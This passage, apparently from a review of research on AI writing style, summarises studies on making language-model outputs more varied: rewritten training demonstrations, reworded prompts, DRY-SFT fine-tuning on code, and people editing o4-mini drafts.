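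A developer whose model shows only shared style should change the guidelines, the register or the rules for selecting answers. If the demonstrations came from too narrow a source, the developer needs a wider range of demonstrators who are free to write differently. If training narrowed the outputs, the remedies are more data per kind of answer, a different objective such as GEM or SED-SFT, a lighter round of preference optimisation, or different sampling. Raising the temperature of a model that already varies as much as its demonstrators would mostly add errors and would not remove the bold labels.

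The evidence on remedies is recent, and none of it comes from a model that someone had first diagnosed in this way.

### Changing the instructions behind the demonstrations

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested something close to new guidelines. The researchers used language models to write three versions of the assistant's side of the same 100,000 conversations. The first version used no special instructions, the second added a description of an invented user's background and typing habits, and the third also added one of 12 response styles, such as compact expert prose or a gentle tone for stressful subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on each version, leaving the instructions out of the training data.

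To measure the effect, researchers rewrote each of 300 new requests in the voices of 12 users. Style diversity is the average distance, in a style embedding, between the replies to the 12 versions of a request.

| Model | Instructions to the writing models | Replies with headings | Median words | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 71.5% | 497 | 0.187 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | User description | 12.9% | 195 | 0.293 |
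| Llama-3.1-8B | User description and response style | 8.2% | 210 | 0.313 |
| Apertus-8B | None | 75.1% | 666 | 0.185 |
| Apertus-8B | User description | 10.2% | 293 | 0.380 |
| Apertus-8B | User description and response style | 7.4% | 299 | 0.275 |

Both the average and the spread changed. For the same kinds of request, the share of replies with headings, a habit many people associate with assistants, fell from about three quarters to about one in ten. Adding the 12 response styles had no consistent effect on the spread, perhaps because the program that assigned them used two of the styles for 43% of the conversations. Each figure comes from a single training run.

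Some of the extra diversity may be due to length, since the more varied replies were less than half as long. A second experiment reduces this worry. Doan and colleagues trained a newer Apertus model on either the original conversations or their rewritten versions, whose assistant turns had similar median lengths (1,131 and 956 characters). Over three training runs, style diversity averaged 0.227 with the original conversations and 0.325 with the rewritten ones, while the content of the replies was about equally stable.

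However, the 12 replies in each comparison answered 12 differently worded messages, and the researchers always took the model's most probable next token. The measure therefore shows how far the model adjusts its style to the user, not how much repeated answers to one message would differ. Someone who always types the same way might get shorter replies with fewer headings and still notice the same voice in all of them.

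### Rewording the request

Users can change the prompt but not the demonstrations. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 subjects, first plainly and then with five rewordings chosen in advance. In three of the rewordings, they asked for a creative metaphor, an original metaphor without clichés, or one inspired by an unexpected field. In the other two, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, or asked it to avoid whatever most language models would write.

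Every rewording raised the average spread of the embeddings within a model. The poet instruction had the largest effect. With it, the effective number of directions in which one model's answers varied rose from 17.4 to 28.9. Longer answers can't explain this, because the poet's answers were about a quarter shorter than the plain ones.

The number of ideas changed much less. A language model sorted samples of the answers by main idea. With the poet instruction, the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be chance (p was at least 0.39). The most common idea fell from 48% to 34% of the answers that could be sorted. But the share of answers that fitted no recurring idea roughly doubled, from 20% to about 40%. The method doesn't show whether those answers were new ideas or just odd ones, so the count may miss a real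 gain.

The rewordings clearly increased the spread of the embeddings, though embeddings capture little about voice. Average length also changed, ranging from 0.74 to 3.01 times the original depending on the rewording, but nobody measured whether the answers moved closer to ordinary prose. They may have moved further away, since 15 models told to be startling could easily share a new set of mannerisms. By one measure of dissimilarity, the poet instruction moved the models' typical answers further apart on only one of 12 subjects.

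### Training on deliberately different answers

Changing the training can make a model's outputs more varied without any special prompt. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) had a small Qwen model solve each programming problem in a set five times. Each time, they showed the model its earlier solutions and asked for a different one. They then fine-tuned it on all five solutions as if it had written each from the problem alone. This method, called DRY-SFT, uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning and changes only the demonstrations.

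Fithian and colleagues measured how much two working solutions to the same problem differed in structure, on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on five solutions it had written independently.

| Programming test | Original model | Trained on independent solutions | Trained with DRY-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.264 |
| MBPP+ | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.286 |
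| DS-1000 | 0.057 | 0.073 | 0.308 |

A model trained on its own independent answers should change little, because it already has the distribution it is being trained on, and the middle column broadly fits this. Ordinary SFT on more varied demonstrations produced a more varied model. The same method could therefore preserve a narrow range or widen it, depending on the answers used for training.

Raising the temperature didn't achieve as much. On HumanEval+, the original model solved the most problems within 100 attempts at a temperature of 2.6, where its structural diversity was 0.175. DRY-SFT lowered the share of problems solved at the first attempt by about two percentage points on two of the tests, and from 35.7% to 29.3% on DS-1000, but it raised the share solved within 100 attempts by 11 to 13 points on every test.

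The researchers also tried the method on nine models. Those with the least varied solutions tended to gain the most, and those whose solutions were already fairly varied didn't benefit, so it makes sense to measure how varied a model's solutions are before applying the method.

DRY-SFT changed how much the answers varied, but Fithian and colleagues tested it only on code and didn't measure average style. In prose, the five answers might tell different stories but share the same friendly opening, because they would all come from one model. The researchers suggest that asking for a particular kind of difference, in wording or in meaning, could steer what the model learns to vary, but they haven't tried it.

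### Editing the draft

The last remedy is to edit the model's output rather than change the model. Baumler and colleagues had 81 people complete six writing tasks in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows, a eulogy or an apology. The participants wrote some of the texts without AI. For the others, they listed the details they wanted, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini and edited it to sound like themselves.

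Editing moved both the average style and the spread between writers partway towards people's unassisted writing. The drafts' similarity to AI writing fell by 0.41 standard deviations, and their similarity to the participant's own unassisted writing rose by 0.55. The drafts moved towards their editor's style more than towards other participants' styles, so people were restoring personal differences as well as making the text sound more human. But the edited texts were still much closer to AI writing than to the same person's unassisted writing. Part of that gap may come from the study design, because each person wrote their unassisted texts for different tasks.

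Texts edited by different people were also more alike than texts the same people wrote unassisted, though less alike than the unedited o4-mini drafts. Baumler and colleagues describe this as reduced diversity. But they measured similarity by cosines, which also rise when texts depart from ordinary prose in the same way, so traces of o4-mini's style left in the edited texts could account for some or all of the added similarity.

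The participants didn't seem to notice what was left of the assistant's style. They rated their edited drafts as representing their own style just as well as the texts they had written alone, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.24). Afterwards, 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit an AI draft than write alone when style matters. The study didn't test whether recipients of such vows and apologies would still notice the assistant's style.
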